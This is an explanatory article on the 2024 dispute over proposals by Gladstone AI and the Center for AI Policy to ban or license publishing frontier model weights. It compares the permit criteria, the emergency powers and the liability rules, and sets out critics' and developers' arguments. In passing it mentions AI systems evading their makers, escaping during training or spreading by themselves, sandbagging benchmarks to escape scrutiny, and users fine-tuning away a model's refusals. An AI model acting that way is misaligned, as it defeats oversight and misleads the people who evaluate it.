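# The Backlash Against Proposals to Ban or License the Publication of AI Model Weights

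## What did the two proposals say about publishing model weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Some developers publish them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. In March and April 2024 two small Washington groups, Gladstone AI and the Center for AI Policy, proposed that the United States ban or license publishing the weights of the most powerful models. They feared that such models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control. Software developers, investors, Meta's leaders and civil-liberties organisations were already resisting such ideas, and the two proposals became targets of that resistance. Neither became law. Much of the dispute is about what the two documents contained, and critics and journalists have often confused the two.

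### Weights, openness and compute

A language model is a very large formula. Its developer starts with arbitrary numbers in the formula, runs text through it, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the formula predicts text well. The final numbers, often many billions of them, are the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the files that contain the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also train it a little further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning and costs far less than the original training.

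A company that keeps its weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Those protections run on the company's servers, so they don't cover copies of published weights that other people run themselves. A published model keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but that habit comes from the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it.

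People often call any downloadable model "open source", but a stricter usage distinguishes open-weights releases from open-source ones. In a draft statute, the AI-policy writer Dean W. Ball defined an open-weights release as one in which the developer makes the model's parameters (another word for weights) available for download. He defined an open-source release as one in which the developer also provides the code and the training data, under a recognised open-source licence. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the White House on telecommunications policy, counts weights as widely available when the public can download them. It names Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the developers that have released models this way, though not always their most advanced ones. The 2024 dispute was about weights, although Gladstone's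 plan used the term "open-access" and Gladstone's staff said "open source" in interviews.

A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights can remove the files from its own website, but copies that people have already made will keep working and circulating. Nor can the developer push a fix to those copies, as a company can with a service it runs itself. It therefore has to judge the model's dangers correctly before release, including any that arise from techniques for altering models that people invent afterwards.

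Both proposals also relied on compute thresholds, which apply rules to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. These are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). A chip that performed a thousand trillion calculations a second would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros), and a thousand such chips would need about twelve days. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows quite what a model can do until it exists. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

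### Gladstone AI's action plan

Gladstone AI was a four-person company that briefed government officials on AI, run by the brothers Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, and Edouard Harris, its chief technology officer. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers had been warning officials about AI since 2021, and many agreed about the risk but said it was another department's job. Eventually the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, took an interest. In October 2022 it invited bids for a study that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, delivered the study on 26 February 2024 and released it to the public on 11 March.

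That origin partly explains the plan's vocabulary. A nonproliferation office tries to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and by that standard a model that anyone can download has already spread. The origin does not make the plan government policy. A disclaimer on the first page states that the views are the authors' own, and the State Department did not respond to TIME's requests for comment.

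The plan drew on conversations with more than 200 people. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone had sought out both sceptics of AI risk and researchers worried about it, and had asked government experts on weapons of mass destruction to attack its analysis. Gladstone's own list includes officials from three governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and contacts at the leading laboratories. Harris also mentioned academics, auditors and civil-society groups. Neither list includes open-source developers as a group, although TIME reports that Gladstone consulted workers at Meta, which publishes weights.

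TIME obtained the full document, 247 pages by its count, before publication, and its account shaped how the public understood the proposals. As TIME described it, the document recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, for example just above the level used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then the strongest models. Above a second, lower threshold, frontier AI companies would need the government's permission to train and deploy new models. The document also recommended that the authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible punishment.

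The training cap alone went well beyond American policy at the time. Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government used compute thresholds to decide who must meet extra monitoring and regulatory requirements, not to forbid training. He thought the government was very unlikely to start forbidding it without some outside shock. The plan also raised a broader control on publication, under which the new agency could explore blocking research papers that make training more efficient, since such advances weaken any compute threshold. The plan acknowledged that this might hurt American industry and might prove unworkable.

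The published executive summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is milder on open models than TIME's summary of the plan. Its thirteen pages mention open models in a single line, in a list of reasons why the threat is hard to contain. The line calls the supply chain for advanced AI "especially prone to proliferation, particularly in the case of open-access AI models", and no rule directly follows it. The recommendations include interim safeguards that the executive branch could impose within one to three years. Later, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with "rulemaking and licensing powers", and a regime of civil and criminal liability. The summary does not propose outlawing the publication of weights.

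TIME's sentence on weights quotes only the word "urgently" from the plan; "consider outlawing" is the magazine's paraphrase. There is little reason to doubt the substance, because the Harris brothers discussed the measure with TIME as their recommendation and defended it. But "urgently consider outlawing" is weaker than "outlaw", and the distinction soon disappeared. The Decoder's news story *Banning open source AI models* opens by saying that the plan suggests banning the publication of open-source models, omitting both "consider" and the restriction to powerful models. Its later paragraphs restore the restriction to advanced models.

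### Why Gladstone wanted limits on release

The authors worried about two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, somebody uses an AI system to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. In the second, which they called loss of control, a system becomes capable enough to evade the people who made it. They argued that spreading the technology makes both more likely, and that open release spreads it fastest.

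In interviews, Edouard Harris explained their case against publishing weights. Once users have a model's weights, they can remove its guardrails easily and cheaply, so a model that looks safe at release may not stay safe for long. Release also can't be undone. "At that point, good luck, all you can do is just take the damage," he told TIME. He also told VentureBeat that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous someone could make an open model. He agreed that letting outsiders tinker with open models helps safety and security, but expected the risks to outweigh that benefit as models grow more powerful.

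Caution is reasonable if nobody can tell how dangerous an altered model might become. But the same lack of measurement left developers with no accepted way to show that a particular model was safe to publish, and regulators with no accepted way to check. The argument also relied on forecasts. VentureBeat noted in the same article that no existing system could fully carry out the attacks in question, and that the evidence so far consisted of early signs.

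The authors also had a more technical reason, based on how they measured safety margins. They borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, it means the time someone starting from nothing would need to train a system equal to the best in existence. As an example, the authors described rules that would keep this time at 18 months for a model as strong as GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions, though they expected regulators to choose their own figures. Publishing weights would make such a margin meaningless, even with limits on computing power, because anyone who could download an equivalent model would not need to train one.

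The brothers did not present this as an attack on open-source software. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said that Gladstone had spent a long time looking for a way to avoid the recommendation, which both brothers expected to be unpopular. He told VentureBeat that controls on release were part of an early phase of stabilisation, after which open releases could grow again, safely, but no date or test marked the end of that phase. Harris and colleagues acknowledged in their summary that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed vetting by experts, and that excessive regulation could harm innovation. These hedges sounded sincere, but a developer reading about possible jail terms had little reason to be reassured.

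### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy was a nonpartisan advocacy organisation that lobbied Congress and federal agencies about catastrophic risk from AI. Its proposal was a draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). The Center formally announced the draft on 9 April 2024, but its web page presenting the draft, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), is dated 11 March, the day Gladstone's plan came out.

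On that page the Center tied the bill to the fourth of five "lines of effort" in Gladstone's plan, the one covering the licensing agency and the liability regime. Both documents call the new agency the Frontier AI Systems Administration, though the bill spells out "AI". The Center praised Gladstone's work and said it was proud to be working alongside the company, but that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion. It did not specify which ones, so the statement leaves it unclear whether the Center also wanted to outlaw the publication of weights. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), the version of the page from 9 April, does not mention Gladstone.

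The bill had no sponsor in Congress. The Center wrote it as model legislation that congressional offices could adopt in whole or in part. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, argued in a press release (Center for AI Policy, 2024) that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk and that the government must be ready to step in quickly in an AI emergency. Both are reasons to regulate every developer of advanced AI, and unlike Edouard Harris, Green-Lowe made no separate argument in the release about open weights.

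*RTFB*, a newsletter essay by the commentator thezvi, who favours regulating frontier AI, is the fullest public reading of the bill and quotes the draft at length. The bill would have the agency sort AI systems into four tiers of concern.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those with less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
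| Medium concern | At first, those with 10^24 FLOP or more that meet no higher tier's test | Register the training plan in advance, test every month, and report and stop training on reaching 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months of passage | Meet further requirements for deployment, which the agency would write within 30 months |

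The 10^24 figure was an initial line between the bottom two tiers, and a developer who crossed it had to register and test. The permit requirement began one tier higher, where the criteria were based on what a system could do. Even so, 10^24 was low. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, by then a year old, was trained with roughly twenty times as much compute. Thezvi, who liked much of the bill, thought the line should have been higher.

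The developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, the weights and deployment. A hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and a substantial addition to it required a new application. A training permit covered one system with the features its developer had declared. A weights permit gave the right to possess one particular set of weights. A deployment permit covered a final version of the model and a defined set of users. The agency would score each application against criteria that it would update at least once a year. The criteria for weights included how well they were protected against theft, whether access was limited to people with the proper permits, and how dangerous the weights were. The bill also had a clause on open-source systems, along with criminal penalties and emergency powers for the president.

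Three randomly chosen officials would rule on each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Developers of narrow tools such as weather forecasting, fraud detection or self-driving cars could use a form of less than two pages, and existing systems were exempt. It is hard to judge how the process would have worked, because the Center left most of the criteria for the agency to write. The main complaint from thezvi was that an applicant could not know beforehand what would be enough for approval.

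### A ban and a permit requirement

A publication ban is a law that forbids the release of certain weights outright. Legislators, or an agency acting for them, decide once for a whole class of models. A developer can argue that its model falls outside the class, but proving the model harmless doesn't help. A permit requirement also forbids release by default, but an agency can allow it case by case. The developer can submit evidence that its model is harmless, and the arguments are about the criteria, the delay, the cost, and how much discretion officials have. NTIA's survey of policy options treated agency review before release as a separate measure from restrictions on the weights themselves.

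Gladstone's plan would have banned the largest training runs, required permission for those below that threshold, and had the authorities consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights. The Center's bill relied on permits. Critics therefore need to answer the two proposals separately. The objection that they would "ban open source" fits Gladstone's plan loosely, since its publication ban would have covered only powerful models, and it fits the Center's bill only with a further argument.

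A permit that no downloadable model could ever qualify for is a ban in practice, whatever the statute calls it. The threshold also matters, whether the rule is a ban or a permit requirement. A ban on only a handful of enormous models would leave most developers alone, while a permit requirement with a low threshold could burden many who posed no danger. Some later proposals try to make approval possible. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, for instance, makes release depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context, with restrictions where there is a credible threat of misuse. Whether the Center's bill left approval possible depended on whether a developer who had given the weights away could still meet its criteria for deployment.

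## Did the Center for AI Policy's bill ban open models?

The Center's draft law, the RAAIA, had no clause banning the publication of weights. Developers of high-concern models would have needed permits, and the agency would have scored open and closed models against the same criteria. But a model with public weights can't meet several of those criteria, so a permit for an open high-concern model would have been very hard to get. Developers of models below the high-concern tier could have published weights without permission.

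### Chilson's attack and the Center's reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy nonprofit, made the fullest attack on the bill. When the draft appeared, he called it the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He later made his case at length in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article also attacked California's SB 1047, a separate bill sponsored by the similarly named Center for AI Safety.

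Chilson wrote that companies would need permits before developing software, and that the agency could attach whatever conditions it liked and halt research on a model that proved too capable. He said its authority would extend "from weather forecasting to weapons". He also wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". He called the emergency powers "dictatorial".

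In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe called this "deeply misleading." He wrote that the bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models, denied that it would force all open-source projects to track their users, and said that Chilson had inflated the length of the emergency powers. He did not respond to the rest of the article, including the passages on permits, criminal penalties and a registry of AI chips.

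The bill lists weather forecasting, along with search engines, recommendation engines and image generators, among the uses that qualify for a short application form. Because developers would still have had to file that form, "explicitly exempts" was too strong. The Center may have used the word loosely, since Thomas Larsen, who helped launch it in 2023, had called an earlier draft's fast track an "exemption". Even so, Chilson's phrase suggested a much heavier burden than the bill imposed. A weather model that took less than 10^24 FLOP to train would have had no duties at all, and a bigger one would have needed a permit only if it met the high-concern test.

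Some of the bill's supporters thought the short form was too generous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argued that eligibility for it should depend on a system's abilities, whatever use the developer declares. Jules Robins, the only person to accept his invitation to read the bill, pointed to a possible loophole, since a model built for one narrow forecasting task might pick up broad abilities along the way.

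Chilson's description of permits fits only the high-concern tier. In that tier, the agency could have set conditions, such as outside audits, limits on computing power, watermarks or compulsory insurance, and could have stopped work. An applicant for a training permit would have had to explain what it would do if the model's abilities departed from its forecast, up to a full halt and a report to the government. Chilson's word "arbitrarily" is harder to support, because applicants could have appealed, eventually to the courts. But most of the scoring rules were still unwritten, so an applicant would have had little to cite on appeal.

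The dispute about users' identities is about one criterion for a weights permit: whether the applicant knows who its customers really are. That criterion was a factor in a score and applied only to high-concern models, so Green-Lowe was right that the bill would not have made every open-source project track its users. But he replied that open-source applicants would pay no fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, and neither point removes the criterion, so Chilson's complaint was close to correct for high-concern open models.

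### The emergency powers

Chilson wrote that the agency's administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe did not dispute that the administrator could act first, but replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The president could also declare an emergency, which by Mowshowitz's reading could last up to a year before Congress had to agree to an extension.

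During such an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. A catch-all clause also allowed any other action, consistent with the rest of the Act, that the administrator considered necessary against an imminent major security risk. Chilson described guards removing people from buildings, hardware and software being destroyed, and the FBI and federal marshals being enlisted. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) openly listed emergency powers among the bill's key provisions, and its 2023 launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, described the Center's aim as building a "stop button for AI" inside the government.

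"Dictatorial" is a strong word for powers that expire and that belong to a president and a Senate-confirmed official, though the catch-all clause gave critics good reason to worry. Mowshowitz also disliked states of emergency, but he accepted these powers because he could not think of another way to stop a dangerous AI project quickly. He thought a president facing such a project would act anyway, and that it was better to have the authority written down.

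An emergency shutdown has little effect on a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines. A regulator who relies on shutdowns therefore has a strong reason to decide on an open model before its release, and the permit criteria reflect that.

### An open model applies for its permits

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model called Heron, whose abilities are close to those of the best models in the world. That alone puts Heron in the high-concern tier, even if nobody has shown that it can do anything dangerous. The company wants to post the weights for anyone to download.

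The company needs four permits. The hardware and training permits cause no special difficulty, because a company can meet their criteria whatever it plans to do with the weights afterwards. These criteria include guarding the computers against theft, fixing a compute budget in advance, predicting the model's abilities and stopping it from escaping during training. The difficulties come from the other two permits. The table lists their criteria, which the agency would have turned into a score.

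| Permit | What the agency would look at | Could Heron do well with public weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the company knows its customers' real identities | Hardly: a sign-up form can collect names, but anyone can pass on a copy |
| Weights | Protection against theft | No: after release there is nothing left to protect |
| Weights | Whether only people with the proper permits have access | No: public release means the opposite |
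| Weights | How dangerous the weights are | Possibly, if tests show little danger |
| Deployment | Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (reliably does what it should) under plausible conditions | No: users can train the good behaviour away |
| Deployment | A plan for tracing the system's use | No |
| Deployment | A plan for keeping it out of places without adequate AI safety laws | No |
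| Deployment | A plan for preventing later changes, such as fine-tuning, that raise the risk | No |
| Deployment | A plan for monitoring it and shutting it down if necessary | No |
| Deployment | Whether it could speed up AI development, or survive and spread by itself | Depends on the model |
| Deployment | Whether it could directly help cause a catastrophe, for instance with bioweapons or hacking | Depends on the model |

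The five failures on deployment are Mowshowitz's verdicts. He counts five out of eight because the bill divided one of the table's items in two. He did not score the weights criteria, but by the same reasoning three of the four would also be failures.

The effect on Heron would have depended on the weights and pass mark, which the bill left to the agency. If all eight deployment items counted equally, a perfect result on the other three would give Heron 37.5%, and an agency with a pass mark of 50% would refuse it. An agency that gave most of the weight to catastrophic danger might approve it if the test results were reassuring. The bill did require the agency to explain any decision not to insist on a listed item, which would have pushed officials towards insisting.

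The weights permit also covered possession. Read literally, the bill would have required everyone who downloaded Heron to have a permit, and a developer who posted the weights publicly would have been giving them to people without one. Even a generous score for the developer wouldn't have solved this. The agency would have had to find a way to cover the public at large, perhaps through a deployment permit that named everyone as a permitted user.

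### What section 8(k) added

The Center evidently saw the difficulty, because section 8(k) dealt with open-source frontier systems separately. It would have required the agency to consider their risks and benefits "fairly". It mentioned the risk that such a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if somebody later found it dangerous, and the benefits that "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development of AI offers society". It also ruled out automatic decisions, so officials would have had to work through all the criteria and could not have refused Heron simply because its weights were public.

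That protection is weaker than it sounds, because working through all the criteria is what produces the poor score. Green-Lowe described the clause as a requirement to apply safety rules fairly "to avoid disadvantaging open approaches", but an official could weigh the benefits of openness in good faith and still refuse the permit. Openness would have counted for something, though the agency would again have decided how much.

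Mowshowitz found the clause laughable. He supported most of the bill, so his conclusion carries more weight than Chilson's. He wrote that if regulators took these criteria seriously, a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period". Depending on the details, a developer might still publish its source code or training data, but not the weights. He argued that anyone who believes a class of models is highly dangerous will write criteria about monitoring, tracing and recall, and that an open model will fail them because its point is that the developer gives up control. He therefore did not regard this result as a drafting error. He expected open-weight advocates to fight any bill that achieved its aims, and complained that none of them had shown him another way to achieve them. He also accepted that people who see little risk of catastrophe should oppose every version of the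 bill.

Mowshowitz's argument treats "high-concern" as a finding of danger, but a model could also land in the tier just by being near the frontier, because nobody yet fully understands such models. His argument is hard to refute for a model with a known dangerous capability. It is weaker for Heron, which has none, because testing might show that the model is harmless, and then it would matter much less that the company cannot recall it. The criteria made little allowance for this, since most of them concern control over the model and only a few concern the danger it poses.

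Models would also have dropped to the medium tier as the frontier advanced, unless they had a dangerous capability, and their developers would then have needed no permit to publish them. A company willing to release weights a generation behind the best models might have kept doing so legally. The bill would have slowed the most capable open releases and left many others alone, at least until the agency changed the thresholds.

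Commenting on the Center's first draft in 2023, Larsen said that it would exempt open models that were already out, and that trying to take those back was hopeless. But he thought it dangerous to release open models at the frontier and wanted to prevent it. The draft set one of its thresholds at 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, because Meta's Llama 2, the best open model at the time, scored 68.9%. He reasoned that regulating anything weaker would achieve little, since people could use Llama 2 instead. His larger worry was that if governments ever halted AI progress, someone could continue it by building on the best open model, so he thought the government needed the power to stop that model from getting better. He added that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe and that the threshold might rise before any law passed. These were his personal views on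 an earlier text, but they suggest that the Center intended the difficulty Heron faces.

Some supporters would have preferred the bill to target open models explicitly. In a comment on a forum copy of Mowshowitz's essay *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, one reader asked for "a strong stand against dangerous open-weight models".

### Liability and prison terms

A permit would not have ended Heron's legal exposure. Section 14 made AI developers strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. It also made liability joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any responsible party. There was an exception for honest error, and courts could add punitive damages. Developers could not argue in their defence that the system was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour.

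The bill's liability rules might have mattered as much to an open developer as the permits. Suppose a stranger strips out Heron's refusals and uses it for a cyberattack. The stranger is untraceable or has no money, so the victim sues the company, which could neither see the misuse nor switch off the copy. How far a court would hold the company responsible is uncertain, but its lawyers would have to plan for the worst. Mowshowitz favours liability for AI developers in principle, but he thought the bill had set it about as high as anyone sanely could and that a compromise would be wise.

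Mowshowitz was less troubled by the criminal penalties. Felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison and covered defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and lying on an application. All of these involve knowledge or open defiance, and he guessed that nobody would fear prison without deserving it. Publishing weights was not itself one of these felonies, but a company whose permit covered only paying customers would knowingly break a condition if it posted the weights online.

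The lesser offences could have reached further into the open-source world. One was using or improving a frontier model without a permit, punishable by six months to a year. On its face, that might cover a hobbyist who fine-tuned a leaked or unlicensed high-concern model at home. Mowshowitz objected that the bill rewarded people for not applying, since a developer who never sought a permit risked a misdemeanour, while one who was refused and went ahead anyway risked a felony. He also thought the draft should have made it a felony, not a misdemeanour, to deliberately lower a model's benchmark scores to escape scrutiny.

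The bill would also have tracked chips, which anyone running a downloaded model needs. According to Chilson, a person who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. Mowshowitz approved of tracking but asked which hardware counted as "high-performance". The rules would barely affect private users if the term covered only data-centre chips, but would affect many of them if it included powerful graphics cards.

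### Limits on Congress and the courts

Chilson's best point was about a part of the bill that Mowshowitz had at first skipped as boilerplate. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can disapprove a new regulation, and the agency may not then reissue it in substantially the same form. The bill would have narrowed that safeguard by treating a rule as new if it "varies at least one material threshold or material consequence by at least 20%".

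Suppose Congress rejected a rule requiring permits for every model above 10^25 FLOP. The agency could reissue it with the threshold lowered to 8 × 10^24, and the 20% change would make it count as a new rule, even though it would be stricter than the one Congress had rejected. Another clause let the agency skip the usual waiting period by declaring that delay would create a major security risk, so the replacement could take effect at once. Chilson was wrong that the bill exempted the administrator from the Act, because Congress could still disapprove each rule, though it would have had to do so again and again. Mowshowitz conceded the point, called the 20% rule "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

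Chilson also objected that the bill worked as a one-way ratchet, and the text largely supports him. If the agency made a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court could set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. An open developer would struggle to produce such evidence, because no one can measure much about what strangers will do with a model. The yearly review of the high-concern thresholds also favored strictness, since it covered whether the thresholds were adequate but not whether they were still necessary. Mowshowitz thought it should cover both. He also disliked the limit on the courts, but considered it narrow enough to accept.

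He conceded nothing on the severability clause. Such clauses routinely keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. This one also asked courts to amend an unconstitutional part, so that it reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed, rather than strike it out and leave the Act ineffective. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, said that the clause came close to declaring AI too frightening for the Constitution to apply. That misreads the clause, which explicitly defers to the Constitution. But it does invite judges to rewrite a statute, and Mowshowitz, who thought this was good law, admitted that the American legal system does not normally allow it. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the broader charge that the whole permit system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and his charge does not depend on this clause.

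Other readers disagreed about whether the bill was competent work. Mowshowitz showed it to one unnamed acquaintance with experience of political campaigns outside AI, who called it "a very good v1" and objected mainly to the creation of a new agency. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* thought that the draft contained at least fifty measures with no precedent in federal legislation, and that enforcing it would almost certainly do more harm than good. The commenter compared it to baking from an invented recipe, where the cook can't tell which ingredient was at fault if the result is bad. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy replaced the bill with a new draft, the Responsible AI Act.

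## How strong was the open-source developers' case?

The developers' main arguments came before both proposals. In 2023, when licensing was still an idea in white papers, its opponents published two texts that together contain most of what developers argued in 2024.

### The case as it stood in 2023

The longer text is an essay by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and named licensing as one way to enforce them. Many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

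Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that a language model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. The only way to stop people misusing a model is therefore to keep it from them and offer a narrow service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But the company's staff still have the whole model. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build its successor, so their lead over outsiders grows with every generation. Howard thought that if AI became as powerful as the white paper warned, the groups with full access could become stronger than any state.

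He considered two futures. In one, progress stalls, and licensing is unnecessary and gives a few firms a valuable market, a result he thought society could live with. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and the concentration of power that licensing creates is itself the disaster. His case therefore does not depend on AI being harmless, and it already covers the dangerous future that advocates of licensing describe in reply.

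Instead of licensing models, Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use them. People who caused harm with a model would be liable, as with other tools. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety check first. Governments would also protect weak points such as benchtop machines that print DNA. He admitted that open source was "not a silver bullet" and that an open model can never offer the safety guarantees of a closed one trained the same way, because anybody can retrain it. Mowshowitz, who was on the opposite side of the debate, reached the same conclusion about the Center's bill.

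Howard's essay reached readers outside software. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), reprinted its abstract and urged readers not to forget "these basic truths". Howard had explored the theme that May in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), written with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

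The other text, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, is much shorter. Mozilla, the group behind the Firefox browser, organised it. The statement accepts that people can abuse open models, but says that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". More than 1,800 people signed, including Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Julien Chaumond of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa.

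Several of these signatories worked for companies that publish weights, but many did not, so commercial interest alone can't explain the statement. It is also milder than its slogan, "openness is an antidote, not a poison". The signatories said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models. Someone who wanted to require permits for a few extremely dangerous models could have signed it.

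### How developers received Gladstone's plan

The reactions to Gladstone that reached the press were short, and the clearest were not about weights. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* collected several from social media. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but said that another person's post summed up his view. The post apparently mocked Gladstone's survey of laboratory staff as unscientific, and one commenter replied that a Twitter poll would have been more representative. Gomez had earlier called it absurd to spend so much public attention on extinction, in a remark quoted in Howard's essay. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once written with interest about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the world. William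 Falcon, who ran an open-source AI development platform, also pushed back.

Weiss-Blatt's point doesn't show whether the plan was sound. The complaint about the survey was fair, and Mowshowitz shared it in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), though he agreed with most of Gladstone's picture of the danger. He called its testimony from inside the laboratories "anecdata" and noted that a sceptic could take the few alarming quotations as coming from the most worried of Gladstone's 200 or so contacts. He wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their laboratory was unprepared.

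Mowshowitz praised one critic, Ben Brooks, for actually reading the document. Brooks is very probably the same person who, according to AI Frontiers, had led public policy at Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion. He drew attention to the plan's compute tiers, which had received little press attention. The table compares them with the thresholds Mowshowitz thought realistic.

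| Tier | Gladstone's figure (FLOP) | Mowshowitz's figure (FLOP) | What it would mean for open weights, on his reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 | Below 10^24 | Developers may publish |
| 2 | From 10^23 | From 10^24 | Unclear: the line would fall somewhere in this tier |
| 3 | From 10^24 | From 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 | Developers must protect the weights, so they may not publish |
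| 4 | From 10^25 | From 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 | Nobody may train the model at all |

GPT-4, trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen in the forbidden tier although it was already on sale. GPT-3.5, its much weaker predecessor, would have fallen in the tier whose weights nobody could publish. A tier 2 model could also enter tier 3 by scoring 70% on MMLU, the same threshold as in the Center's first draft.

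A representative of Gladstone replied under the essay that all these numbers were examples of how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that the plan said so in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that an example should be the figure one would really choose. He was right about that. Developers had no other figures to go on, and a GPT-4-level open model was a realistic prospect. The Decoder noted at the time that a ban would affect Meta's planned Llama 3, which many expected to reach that level.

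The plan's proposed controls on research also came close to covering ordinary open-source work. Gladstone gave three examples of advances made outside the big laboratories: DPO, a method of training models on people's preferences; FlashAttention, which speeds up a core calculation; and AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal in steps. Developers widely used such methods and programs. Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the plan went too far.

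### Do released models add much risk?

The developers' most influential argument concerned marginal risk, the danger a released model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, made this argument to the Commerce Department in a joint letter that March. The letter was part of a federal consultation on open models, not a response to Gladstone.

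Suppose somebody uses a newly published model to write a program that breaks into a server. On the marginal-risk view, that alone doesn't justify a ban, because banning the model would achieve little if a search engine, a paid chatbot or last year's open model would have helped as much. Advocates of restrictions sometimes reason in the same way. Mowshowitz thought a leak of GPT-3.5's weights would matter little, since better models would soon make it irrelevant. He also thought a closed model's good behaviour was weak evidence that it would be safe to publish, and that the existence of a stronger open model was better evidence. Later that year, NTIA also found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, though it did not rule them out for the future.

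Edouard Harris's points about irreversible release and unmeasured danger are the reply to this. Measurement is a problem because a model's abilities can grow after its release. Meta published the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had a technique for teaching an existing model to reason at length using only about a thousand worked examples. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could apply it to them, and no safety test in July 2024 could have covered it.

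The irreversibility argument has limits, though. Copies of a released model last forever, but their advantage fades as rivals overtake the model and defenders patch the weaknesses it can exploit. A regulator should worry about a permanent release when the model could cause a catastrophe regardless of what else is available by then. Howard turned irreversibility against licensing, warning that its effects might be impossible to undo once it had concentrated power. Harris has the stronger argument because legislatures can repeal a statute but nobody can recall a file, although repeal is hard once the firms that benefit have grown strong.

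The marginal-risk argument also weakens over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a regulator compares each model only with the last one published, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any release failing the test. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open model existed, would avoid this, but the results would no longer be reassuring.

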